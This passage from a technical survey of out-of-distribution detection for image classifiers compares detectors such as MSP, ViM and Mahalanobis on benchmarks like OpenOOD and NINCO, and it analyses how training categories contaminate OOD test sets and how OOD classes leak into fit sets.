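| OOD set | Group | Images | MSP | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 49,000 | 72.09 | 65.54 |
| NINCO | Near | 5,879 | 79.95 | 78.62 |
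| iNaturalist | Far | 10,000 | 88.41 | 89.56 |
| Textures | Far | 5,160 | 82.43 | 97.97 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 15,869 | 84.86 | 90.50 |

MSP has the better average on near-OOD datasets and ViM on far-OOD datasets, but most of MSP's lead comes from SSB-hard and most of ViM's from Textures. On NINCO and iNaturalist, the two detectors score within about a point of each other.

A single average over all five sets would hide the reversal, and the winner would depend on the weighting. ViM beats MSP by 84.4% to 81.5% when each dataset counts equally, but MSP wins by 77.5% to 75.8% when the sets are merged and each image counts equally, because SSB-hard supplies 57% of the images. Both averages are valid, but a real system will probably meet a different mixture of images.

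### Far images that are harder than near ones

In the CIFAR-100 column, MSP does better on the near group than on the far group. Version 1 of OpenOOD, which used a slightly different far group, had almost the same result (80.1% near and 77.6% far). *AOE* reports an FPR95 of 54.80% on the near group and 58.70% on the far group, so the far images are harder by that metric too.

ODIN, the energy score and ReAct also do slightly better on the near group for CIFAR-100. But the detectors that compare an image's features with those of the training images do better on the far group, by 2 points for nearest neighbours and almost 11 for Mahalanobis.

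Tajwar and colleagues show how this could happen with a toy example in which the inputs are points on a plane. One ID category is clustered around (−10, −10) and the other around (−2, −2). A linear classifier separates them with a boundary roughly halfway between, and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary. The OOD points lie around (6.5, 6.5), about three times as far from the boundary as the ID points. The classifier is therefore more confident about the OOD points than about any ID point, and MSP has an AUROC of 0%. A detector that measures the distance to the closest training point scores 100%.

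In a second toy example, the OOD points lie near the boundary between the two categories. MSP scores 100% because the classifier has low confidence on them. The distance detector scores only 32.5% because a few stray training points lie beside the OOD points.

Something similar may happen with images. A CIFAR-10 cat looks a bit like several CIFAR-100 categories, including leopard, tiger, lion and fox. If the classifier divides its softmax shares among them, the largest share is low and MSP flags the cat correctly. A handwritten digit resembles none of the 100 categories, but its features may still fall deep inside one category's region, and then the largest share is high. This explanation fits the pattern across detectors, but the toy examples show only that the effect is possible, not that it causes the CIFAR-100 result.

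TinyImageNet may also raise the near average in OpenOOD, if it is the easier near set there too. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments on photographs, with CIFAR-100 as ID, MSP scored 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 81.2% on TinyImageNet. The 3.1-point difference may reflect TinyImageNet's different source and processing more than its categories.

The anomaly disappears with a detector built on CLIP, the pair of networks that match images to captions. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests such a detector with CIFAR-100 as ID, and it scores 84.19% on CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on MNIST. An ordinary classifier's confidence is therefore a poor way to tell the digits apart from CIFAR-100, even though the two aren't inherently hard to separate.

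Faces are another exception. A portrait has less in common with CIFAR-10's categories than a leopard from CIFAR-100 does, yet portraits were much harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as ID, MSP scored 86.7% on CIFAR-100 but only 74.3% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Mahalanobis scored 89.7% and 76.0%, so the choice of detector doesn't explain the gap.

### Rankings that change with the dataset

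These scores come from a wider comparison by Tajwar and colleagues, who noticed that papers introducing a detector usually claimed to beat earlier ones, but each on its own selection of datasets. They trained a ResNet-34 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested each network against up to six other datasets. After dropping two pairs with obvious overlap, they had 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The table shows how many of the 16 the first detector won, without any tuning on OOD images.

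| Comparison | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |

No detector won every time, but with all the training images, Mahalanobis beat MSP in 14 of 16 comparisons, and "inconsistent" is a strong word for that record. It lost only when CIFAR-100 was ID and the OOD set was CIFAR-10 or STL-10, which has almost the same categories as CIFAR-10. Those are the most obviously near pairs for CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis is also weak on near sets in OpenOOD v1.5, where it trails MSP by more than 21 points on the near group for CIFAR-100.

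The amount of training data had a larger effect on the ranking. With a tenth of the data, Mahalanobis went from beating ODIN on most pairs to losing on most. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate well. They conclude that the task as usually posed is too broad for any one detector to be best, and that researchers should study narrower versions of it. That seems right for anyone choosing a detector, since one that wins a benchmark with 50,000 training images may be a poor choice for a hospital with 5,000.

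### Comparisons across networks and training methods

Newer studies vary the network as well as the dataset. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detectors on two networks. They trained VGG-13, a small convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. SVHN was mid for CIFAR but far for TinyImageNet.

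They used statistical tests to find all the detectors that were indistinguishable from the best one. On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit did best on near sets. As the sets got farther away, detectors that use the geometry of the features, such as the distance to the classifier's decision boundary, did best instead. This resembles the contrast between MSP and ViM on ImageNet-1K. The transformer did not show this pattern. Detectors that measure how well a few main directions can reconstruct an image's features were among its best at every distance.

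These results aren't directly comparable with OpenOOD's. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use AUGRC instead of AUROC, and they leave out the ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Their six OOD sets contain scenes, digits and textures rather than everyday objects like CIFAR's, so "near" means only the nearest of these six. One of the six is the shrunken version of LSUN, whose images have resizing artefacts.

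They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a network without using any OOD images. Their predictor uses how tightly the training features cluster within each category. They trained it on VGG-13 networks and used it to shortlist detectors for ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The best detector on the shortlist came closer to the true best than any single fixed choice did, cutting the average shortfall by 55% on near sets and 80% on far sets. On 47 ImageNet models, though, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

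In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. They used OpenOOD's near and far sets and added an "extreme" group of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, plus synthetic images. The extreme group is a sensible place for MNIST, which was part of the far group in 2022.

OOD detection tended to improve with classifier accuracy, as many researchers assume, but only up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe (correlation 0.38). Above that, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose, although the correlation was very weak (−0.08). Recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend training images, raise accuracy but squeeze the logits into a narrower range, so ID and OOD scores overlap more. This greatly worsened detection with ReAct but hardly affected Gram matrices. The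 choice of model and detector affected near-OOD scores less than scores on the extreme and synthetic images.

In the 2023 table, ASH was the best detector for ImageNet-1K and Mahalanobis was the worst. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a new OOD set built from images in ImageNet-1K's validation set and tests 21 detectors on eight models. On this set, however, some version of the Mahalanobis detector was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every model. ASH was in the weakest group, with AUROCs between 47.6% and 70.4%.

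Improved versions of Mahalanobis explain part of the turnaround. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that a version which first scales all feature vectors to the same length was the best detector in 34% of their ImageNet tests, compared with 6% for the original.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

OpenOOD's website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has hosted public leaderboards for these benchmarks since June 2023. New papers still use that year's scores as baselines. For example, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists MSP's far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K as 85.23%, the same figure as in 2023. These repeated baselines can make the field look more static than it is.

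Results for newer scores come from other networks. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports results for several networks on the same five OOD sets. The table compares one network's results, averaged by group, with those for the 2023 ResNet-50.

| Detector | 2023: near / far | Gap | 2026: near / far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 / 85.2 | 9.2 | 80.6 / 89.7 | 9.0 |
| Energy | 75.9 / 89.5 | 13.6 | 81.6 / 92.2 | 10.6 |
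| ReAct | 77.4 / 93.7 | 16.3 | 81.6 / 92.2 | 10.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 / 90.2 | 19.1 | 81.4 / 93.8 | 12.4 |
| ViM | 72.1 / 92.7 | 20.6 | 83.4 / 94.9 | 11.6 |

By this measure, the gap has narrowed for every detector except MSP, whose gap has barely changed. Near-OOD scores rose by 4 to 11 points, while far-OOD scores had less room to rise. ViM now beats MSP on both groups, so the reversal from 2023 is gone, at least on this network. MSP still leads slightly on SSB-hard, by 76.88% to 76.48%. ReAct no longer beats the plain energy score.

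Better training can narrow the gap between near and far scores without a new architecture. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each training image. On ImageNet-1K, the near score of the detection method ASH rose from 78.2% to 82.2%, while its far score rose only from 95.7% to 96.1%.

The results look much worse when measured by FPR95. On the 2026 network, ViM has an FPR95 of 3.23% on iNaturalist, a far set, and 73.33% on SSB-hard, a near set. MSP has 27.43% and 74.52%, so ViM's advantage is 24.2 percentage points on iNaturalist but only 1.2 on SSB-hard. Some SSB-hard images show training categories, which limits how well any detector can do there, but NINCO doesn't have that problem and ViM's FPR95 on it is still 43.67%.

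On the CIFAR benchmarks, CLIP has made the difference between easy and hard sets more obvious. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* separates CIFAR-10 from MNIST with an AUROC of 100%, and from CIFAR-100 with 91.81%. The MNIST score can't improve, so any further progress has to come from near sets such as CIFAR-100.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* introduces a harder test set. Its OOD images come from the same collection as the ID images, so a detector cannot use a difference in source to separate them. EVA02-L, the model that does best on the paper's other OOD datasets, has an average FPR95 of 21.2% on them with the best detector for each. On the new set its FPR95 is 65.0%, and no combination of model and detector gets below 64.4%.

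## Training categories hidden in the out-of-distribution test images

An OOD test scores detectors unfairly if some of its images show training categories, and such images are hard to avoid because ImageNet-1K covers so many categories.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked the OOD datasets commonly paired with ImageNet-1K and found training categories in all of them. The paper counts an image as OOD only if it shows no object from any training category, even in the background.

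### Categorical and incidental contamination

Categorical contamination means that an OOD class is the same as a training category or part of one. The OOD set Places contains scene photographs from 50 classes of Places365, which its compilers chose because they believed ImageNet-1K lacked them. However, the class "hayfield" overlaps with ImageNet-1K's hay category, "cornfield" with corn, and "lagoon" with seashore and lakeshore. In Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, the largest group is fungi, which largely coincides with ImageNet-1K's mushroom category.

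Incidental contamination means that an image from a valid OOD class also shows an object from a training category. A photograph of the sky may include a plane, and a photograph of a table knife may include a plate. The "striped" class in the Textures dataset is valid because ImageNet-1K has no category for stripes, but its images often show zebras, which are a training category.

Comparing lists of labels can find only some categorical contamination, because an image may show a training category that its label doesn't name, such as a zebra in a picture labelled "striped". An earlier team had removed four Textures classes (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled) that matched training categories, but about 20% of the images in the remaining 43 classes still showed a training category.

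The WordNet hierarchy doesn't reveal every overlap either. ImageNet-21K has a category called "police dog", which WordNet places neither above nor below any other category of dog. Most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are a training category in ImageNet-1K. Smaller benchmarks also need cleaning. For example, both TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain dogs.

### What contamination does to the scores

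Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each dataset for training categories and left unclear images out of the count. The share that showed a training category ranged from 2.5% for iNaturalist plants to 59.5% for Places. With 400 images, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so more than half of the images in Places and in Species almost certainly show a training category.

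We can calculate the effect on AUROC and FPR95 from these shares if we assume that the detector scores OOD images of training categories exactly as it scores ordinary ID test images. Let $p$ be the share of the OOD set that shows training categories.

For AUROC, a random image from the OOD set is truly OOD with probability $1-p$, and a random ID image then scores higher with probability $A$, the AUROC on a clean set. With probability $p$ both images are in effect ID, and each is equally likely to score higher. The measured AUROC is therefore

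$$(1-p)A + 0.5p.$$

For FPR95, the threshold depends only on the ID test images, so contamination of the OOD set doesn't move it. The detector accepts a share $F$ of the truly OOD images and 95% of the contaminating ones. The measured FPR95 is

$$(1-p)F + 0.95p.$$

A perfect detector has $A = 100\%$ and $F = 0$, but on Species, where $p = 0.57$, it would get an AUROC of only 71.5% and an FPR95 of 54%. The table gives the same calculation for every dataset in the survey.

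| OOD set | Images showing a training category | Perfect detector's AUROC | Perfect detector's FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% | 56.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5% | 54.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 73.3% | 50.7% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% | 39.5% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 80.9% | 36.3% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 84.0% | 30.5% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% | 86.6% | 25.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% | 24.3% |
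| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 89.9% | 19.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% | 2.4% |

Contamination also brings detectors' scores closer together. Both formulas multiply the difference between two detectors by $1-p$, so a 10-point lead on clean images would be 4.3 points on Species.

### When recognising an object counts as a mistake

If every detector scored the contaminating images like ordinary in-distribution images, contamination would shrink the gaps between detectors but not change their ranking. The ranking can change when one classifier recognises the hidden objects and another does not.

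Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a vision transformer and a weaker ResNet-50. Both use MSP as their score, and for both, a threshold of 38% accepts 95% of ID images. One test image shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet-1K category. The transformer recognises the pole with high confidence and accepts the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. The ResNet-50 has low confidence in every category, so it flags the image, which the benchmark counts as correct.

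Another image shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not a training category, with oranges in the background. The transformer recognises the oranges and is again marked wrong. The ResNet-50 wrongly predicts "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is below the threshold, so it gets credit for flagging the image.

Whether the flying fox image should count as out-of-distribution is debatable. Someone who wants to know about unfamiliar animals would want the detector to flag it, whatever is in the background, but "orange" is a correct label for part of the picture. Removing the image from the test avoids having to choose.

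These examples show that a better classifier can lose points on particular images. The results for whole datasets give some idea of how often this happens. The table shows the FPR95 of two detectors on one vision transformer, before and after cleaning the samples of 400.

| Detector | Places, all images | Places, cleaned | Species, all images | Species, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% | 66.2% | 40.7% |
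| Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% | 49.5% | 16.3% |

On Places, cleaning increases the Mahalanobis detector's lead over MSP from 1.2 points to 7.9. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that the Mahalanobis detector gains more than MSP on every dataset they compare, and they argue that contamination puts better models at a disadvantage.

However, the larger gain could be purely arithmetic. If a detector accepts a share $R$ of the contaminating images, cleaning lowers its FPR95 by $p(R-F)$. If two detectors have the same $R$, the one with the lower $F$ therefore gains more.

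The figures in the table imply that Mahalanobis accepted about 74% of the images that the cleaning removed from Places, and MSP about 71%, so the benchmark penalised Mahalanobis slightly more. On Species, Mahalanobis accepted about 75% of the removed images and MSP about 86%, so the benchmark penalised MSP more.

In the same appendix, a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) pretrained on ImageNet-21K classifies ImageNet-1K images with 86.3% accuracy, and a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K reaches 81.1%. With MSP on Places, the ConvNeXt's FPR95 is 22.9 points lower than the transformer's on the clean images but only 13.3 points lower on all the images, so contamination makes its lead look much smaller.

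### Testing the formulas on Species

Zhang and colleagues measured AUROC on the full Species set of 10,000 images and on the 172 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had found to be clean. With a ResNet-50, MSP scored 84.4% on the clean images and 75.2% on the full set. The formula predicts $0.43 \times 84.4 + 0.5 \times 57 \approx 65\%$ for the full set, which is ten points too low.

The assumption about the contaminating images must therefore be wrong. A more general formula replaces the 0.5 with $B$, the probability that an ordinary ID image scores higher than a contaminating image:

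$$(1-p)A + pB.$$

For MSP on Species, this gives $B \approx 68\%$. MSP tends to score the contaminating images as more OOD than ordinary ID images, for which $B$ would be 50%, but less OOD than truly OOD images, for which the corresponding figure is 84%.

There are several likely reasons. ImageNet photographs usually show their category prominently, whereas a contaminating object may be small, partly hidden or in the background. If an image contains two things, the classifier may split its softmax probability between them, which lowers the maximum. Categorical contamination can have a similar effect, because a fungus may meet the definition of a mushroom but look unlike the mushrooms in the training set.

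Detectors also differ in how they treat these images. The same calculation gives a $B$ of 54% for Mahalanobis, 60% for ViM and 73% for ASH. ASH has the highest AUROC on the full Species set, 79.5%, and part of that score comes from rating images of training categories as unfamiliar. It also has the highest AUROC on the clean images, 88.4%.

EVA02-L, a recent classifier, does better on two of these datasets than the first formulas would allow for a perfect detector. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that its FPR95 is 40.2% on Species and 33.1% on SSB-hard, using the best of 21 detectors for each dataset. A perfect detector that accepted 95% of the contaminating images would get 54% and 40%. If the survey's shares hold for the full datasets, the detectors must have flagged at least 29% of the contaminating images in Species and 20% of those in SSB-hard, which the benchmark counts as successes.

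Contamination lowers the score of a detector that recognises the hidden objects and raises the score of one that flags them as out-of-distribution along with everything else.

### Why OpenOOD kept four of the datasets

Zhang and colleagues compared full and clean sets to decide which datasets belonged in OpenOOD v1.5. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on a ResNet-50, first for the full set and then for the clean subset. Relative Mahalanobis takes an image's distance to the nearest category and subtracts its distance to the whole training set. For Textures, the survey's share is for the 43-class version that OpenOOD uses.

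| OOD set | Share ID | Clean images | MSP | Relative Mahalanobis | GradNorm | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 57.0% | 172 | 75.2 / 84.4 | 78.2 / 86.8 | 75.8 / 82.5 | 68.8 / 80.5 |
| Places | 59.5% | 153 | 80.6 / 86.0 | 73.3 / 80.1 | 86.1 / 89.3 | 79.9 / 85.7 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 208 | 72.1 / 75.6 | 71.8 / 77.2 | 71.9 / 68.2 | 65.5 / 65.8 |
| Textures | 20.0% | 288 | 82.4 / 82.8 | 86.1 / 87.6 | 92.1 / 91.7 | 98.0 / 98.0 |
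| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 368 | 84.9 / 84.1 | 85.8 / 85.8 | 84.8 / 84.0 | 90.5 / 91.4 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 383 | 88.4 / 88.8 | 87.2 / 86.8 | 93.9 / 93.7 | 89.6 / 90.0 |

Scores on Species and Places rose a lot after cleaning, so Zhang and colleagues left both out of the benchmark. They found no noticeable difference on the other four datasets and kept them. They reason that the few contaminated images among the 400 matter much less in a large dataset.

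That explanation is mistaken, because the 400 images are a random sample. If 41.6% of them show training categories, then roughly 20,000 of the 49,000 images in SSB-hard do too.

The measurements still support the decision for iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. So few of their images are contaminated that even the simple formula predicts MSP will lose less than two points on either set. Random variation in the clean subsets could easily hide an effect of that size.

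Textures is different. About a fifth of its images show a training category, yet ViM's AUROC is 98.0% with or without them. If ViM had scored those images like ordinary in-distribution images, its AUROC on the full set would have been about 88%, so it must give them almost the same scores as the other textures. A close-up of zebra stripes looks little like a typical ImageNet photograph of a zebra, and ViM may be responding to that difference in appearance. A detector that recognised the training categories in these images would get a lower AUROC on the full set.

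Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for ImageNet-200, where MSP gained 8.3 points on Species but only 1.7 on SSB-hard. This is weaker evidence about contamination because Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images showing any ImageNet-1K category, and an ImageNet-200 classifier is not trained on 800 of those categories. Many of the images they removed are therefore valid OOD images in this test.

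### The SSB-hard results

The 19 detectors in the ImageNet-1K comparison score on average only 0.8 points higher on the clean SSB-hard images than on the full set, but individual changes range from a gain of 5.4 points for relative Mahalanobis to a loss of 3.7 for GradNorm. These two detectors are nearly level on the full set, at 71.8% and 71.9%, but relative Mahalanobis is 9 points ahead on the clean images.

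GradNorm's score fell after the cleaning, which means that the removed images had been raising it. GradNorm had rated these images as less familiar than the truly OOD images, although many of them showed training categories. A detector of new categories should rate images of training categories as more familiar than OOD images.

Some of this may be chance, because the clean subset contains only 208 images. The standard error of an AUROC near 75% is then at most 3 points and probably closer to 2, so GradNorm's drop alone is weak evidence. The 9-point change in the gap between the two detectors is less likely to be chance because both scored the same images, although these two are the extremes out of 19.

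Using the clean version of SSB-hard instead of the full one would change OpenOOD's ranking, since SSB-hard supplies half of the near-OOD score for ImageNet-1K. On the full sets, ASH leads relative Mahalanobis by 78.2% to 77.0%. With the clean SSB-hard results, ASH would drop to 77.6% and relative Mahalanobis would rank first with 79.7%. MSP's lead over ViM on SSB-hard would grow from 6.6 points to 9.8, so contamination does not explain why MSP beats ViM there.

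The effect on FPR95 can be larger with a stronger classifier. Cleaning removed 192 of the 400 images in the SSB-hard sample. The appendix to *In or Out?* labels some figures as results for the full sample, but they seem to cover only the removed images, because they match whole numbers out of 192. If so, MSP with the pretrained ConvNeXt accepted 77.1% of the removed images and 51.0% of the clean ones, or 63.5% of the whole sample, and cleaning lowers the FPR95 by 12.5 points.

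Zhang and colleagues had a practical reason to prefer the full set, because 208 images are too few to distinguish detectors whose scores differ by a point or two. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest reporting results on both the cleaned samples and the original datasets. Reporting both seems better for SSB-hard, at least until someone cleans more of it.

### How NINCO was made

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), the other near-OOD set for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5. They argue that a set can be both clean and difficult only if people check every image. An automatic filter that could find all the hidden training categories could already do the task that the dataset is meant to test.

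NINCO's 5,879 images fall into 64 classes. Of these, 35 come from the Species dataset and seven from Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes. The others include household objects, scenes and pictures from websites. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for variety and difficulty, so the classes aren't a random sample of everything a classifier might encounter.

They consulted WordNet's definitions, iNaturalist's classification of species and Wikipedia to decide whether each class was really new. ImageNet categories often have several names, and a new class had to fall outside all of them. For example, the orangutan category also lists *Pongo pygmaeus*, which is only the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan doesn't fit that name, but it is still an orangutan, so it can't be an OOD class. The northern elephant seal qualifies as an OOD class because it is not a sea lion and fits no other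 training category.

They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. They displayed a vision transformer's top five predicted categories beside each image as a reminder of what to look for. They removed any image that showed any part of an object from a training category. They also removed images that did not show the OOD object itself, such as photographs of an animal's tracks.

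When the people checking the images could not tell whether one contained a training category, they left it out. This protects detectors from unfair penalties, but it also removes some of the hardest cases that a real system would encounter. An image could still have stayed in the test set if both the transformer and the people overlooked an object from a training category.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* rechecked 474 validation images that annotators in an earlier project had marked as showing none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Using reverse image searches and descriptions from an AI model, it confirmed 205 images as OOD, found a training category in 197 and could not settle the other 72. These images were unusually difficult to judge, and experts had identified most of the species in NINCO, so NINCO's error rate is probably far lower.

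Researchers still use NINCO because of these checks. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a reliable benchmark and also uses ImageNet-OOD, another hand-curated set.

### What NINCO revealed about detectors

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a range of detection methods on 26 classifiers. They computed the FPR95 for each of the 64 classes and averaged the results, so every class counts equally, whether it has 31 images or 176. The table gives this average for some of the classifiers.

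| Classifier | Accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 32.6% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-1K only | 81.1% | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% | 69.4% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 86.3% | 47.2% | 49.6% | 42.4% | 41.5% |
| EfficientNet, pretrained on 300 million other images | 86.8% | 63.2% | 87.4% | 68.7% | 89.2% |
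| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only | 80.4% | 72.4% | 85.9% | 69.5% | 78.6% |

Mahalanobis on the pretrained vision transformer had the best result of any combination, but it was worse than MSP on the other two pretrained networks in the table and on the ResNet-50. Few methods beat MSP consistently across classifiers. Relative Mahalanobis did so fairly reliably, as did detectors that measure the angle between an image's features and the average features of each category.

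More accurate classifiers did not always detect out-of-distribution images better. The EfficientNet is the most accurate classifier in the table, but its best detector had an FPR95 of 55.7%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped most. ImageNet-21K includes many of NINCO's classes, but the benefit was not clearly different for the NINCO classes it lacks.

The averages hide large differences between classes. The pretrained vision transformer with Mahalanobis wrongly accepted no pictures of sweet peas but 98% of those of Galápagos fur seals, which it often took for sea lions. A version of the network trained to recognise ImageNet-21K's categories correctly named 92% of the seal pictures, so the images contain enough information to tell the animals apart. The detector also accepted 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos, although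 people would find these foods easier to tell apart than fur seals and sea lions.

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests" made of simple synthetic images, such as plain colours, stripes and noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis accepted every completely black, white or grey image. A broken or covered camera could produce such images, and testing only on natural photographs would not reveal this problem.

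### Unknown categories among the ID images

The ID side of the test can also contain errors. Besides the 474 images above, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* rechecked 2,123 validation images that earlier annotators had marked as uncertain. It found a total of 655 images that belong to none of the 1,000 categories, about 1.3% of the validation set. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

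A detector that flags the barb is right, but an ordinary benchmark counts the image as a wrongly rejected ID image. These errors also shift the threshold used to compute FPR95. Accepting 95% of 50,000 images means rejecting 2,500. If a perfect detector gave the 655 unknown images the lowest scores, it would reject them and only 1,845 genuine ID images. The threshold would then accept 96.3% of the genuine images, slightly more than the intended 95%.

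Current detectors accept most of the 655 images, so the shift is even smaller in practice. It is minor compared with the contamination of SSB-hard or Species, where about half of the supposedly unknown images contain training categories.

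## Out-of-distribution categories hidden in the training data

An OOD test can mislead even when all its labels are correct. Trucks are OOD for an animal classifier because they aren't one of its classes, but the network may have learned to recognise them before it was trained on animals.

An "unknown" category can turn up in several kinds of data before the test, with different effects on the score.

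| Data that already contain the category | Effect on the measured score |
|---|---|
| The detector's fit set | Lowers it, often to an AUROC of about 50% or less |
| Outliers for training, or test images for choosing settings | Raises it |
| The network's pretraining data | Usually raises it, by an amount that is hard to isolate |

### A trained class in the fit set

A detector learns what is familiar from its fit set. If that set includes a category that the tester labels OOD, the detector should accept that category, but the test counts each acceptance as an error.

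*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes such a case in a benchmark of scanned documents. The detector switches off random groups of attention heads (components of a transformer network), records how a document's features change, and computes a Mahalanobis score from those changes. With memos as the OOD class, its AUROC was 32.6%, so it usually rated memos as more familiar than ID documents. The network had been trained on memos, and the fit set also contained them.

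When Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. Two ordinary detectors improved as well.

| Detector | Memos in training and fit set | Memos deleted, network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off attention heads | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.4% | 92.4% |

A leaked class tends to have an AUROC around 50% because the detector treats it as one more ID category. Suppose the fit set covers all categories, each has the same number of test images, and a tester calls one category OOD at a time. Let $a_{cj}$ be the probability that a random image of category $j$ scores higher than a random image of category $c$. With $c$ as OOD, the AUROC is the average of $a_{cj}$ over the other categories. Since $a_{cj} + a_{jc} = 1$, the average AUROC over all choices of $c$ is exactly 50%. Categories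 whose images score higher than those of most others have an AUROC below 50%, and memos were evidently one of them.

Balachandran later leaked 20 classes or groups of classes on purpose, using image classifiers. The Mahalanobis AUROCs for these leaks range from 25% to 76% and average 49.9%.

### A test for the leak

Balachandran proposes a test for leaks that works on stored features and needs no retraining. It compares a supervised AUROC with an unsupervised one. The supervised AUROC comes from linear discriminant analysis, which uses labelled ID and OOD examples to find the direction that best separates them. The unsupervised AUROC is the better result of Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours, which use only the fit set. The test reports a leak if the supervised AUROC is at least 95% and the unsupervised one is below 65%.

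The reasoning is that a network trained on a class has learned to tell it apart from the others, so a supervised method can separate it almost perfectly. For memos, the supervised AUROC was 100%. A class the network hasn't trained on may be hard for both supervised and unsupervised methods. The unsupervised detectors scored 51% to 60% on posts about Mac hardware, which the text classifier had never trained on, and the supervised method reached only 88.2%.

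To validate the test, Balachandran trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which gave four networks and 52 settings.

| Setting | Number | Best unsupervised AUROC | Flagged as leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD class in the fit set | 20 | 25–78% | 18 |
| Same class removed from the fit set, network unchanged | 20 | 81–100% | 0 |
| OOD images from another dataset | 12 | 64–100% | 1 |

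The test therefore detected 18 of the 20 leaks and wrongly flagged one of the 32 clean settings. Both missed leaks involved CIFAR-10's cats, which the detectors score as somewhat out-of-distribution even when the fit set contains them. The false alarm was the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, two datasets that are hard to tell apart.

In these results, every setting with an unsupervised AUROC below 65% also had a supervised AUROC above 95%, so a test using only the unsupervised AUROC would have flagged the same 19 settings. The supervised half of the test was still needed to avoid wrongly flagging the Mac hardware posts.

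The test is also unreliable on the leak that prompted it. Using the document network's ordinary features, it flagged the memos in only two of five runs. It worked with features obtained by switching off attention heads, but in a check on images, using those features also led it to flag three of five clean controls.

Removing the suspect class from the fit set and refitting the detector is a more reliable check. In the matched settings above, the AUROC rose every time. The new score may be too high, though, because the network has still trained on the class, and a fair score requires retraining without it. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the five removed classes scored between 99.0% and 99.7%, compared with 92.6% for CIFAR-100, whose images the network had not seen in its CIFAR-10 training. The CIFAR-100 categories may be harder, but a network that has learned to group cars together will also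 make cars stand out once the fit set lacks them.

Balachandran then ran the test on 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and it flagged only the same CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pair as before. This kind of leak can't normally occur when the OOD images come from another dataset and the tester fits the detector only on ID training images, so the audit mostly measured false alarms. Passing the test doesn't show that an OOD category is new, since STL-10 passed as an OOD set for CIFAR-10 although it shares nine of the ten categories.

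### Low scores without a leak

AUROC can also fall below 50% when the tester has removed the OOD class properly. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) held out one category of a dataset at a time and fitted detectors to the rest without using category labels. If the held-out images lie in the middle of the others, a detector that measures distance or density will rate them as familiar.

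They measure this overlap with a neighbourhood leakage index. For each image $i$ they find the $k$ nearest neighbours and compute the share with a different label:

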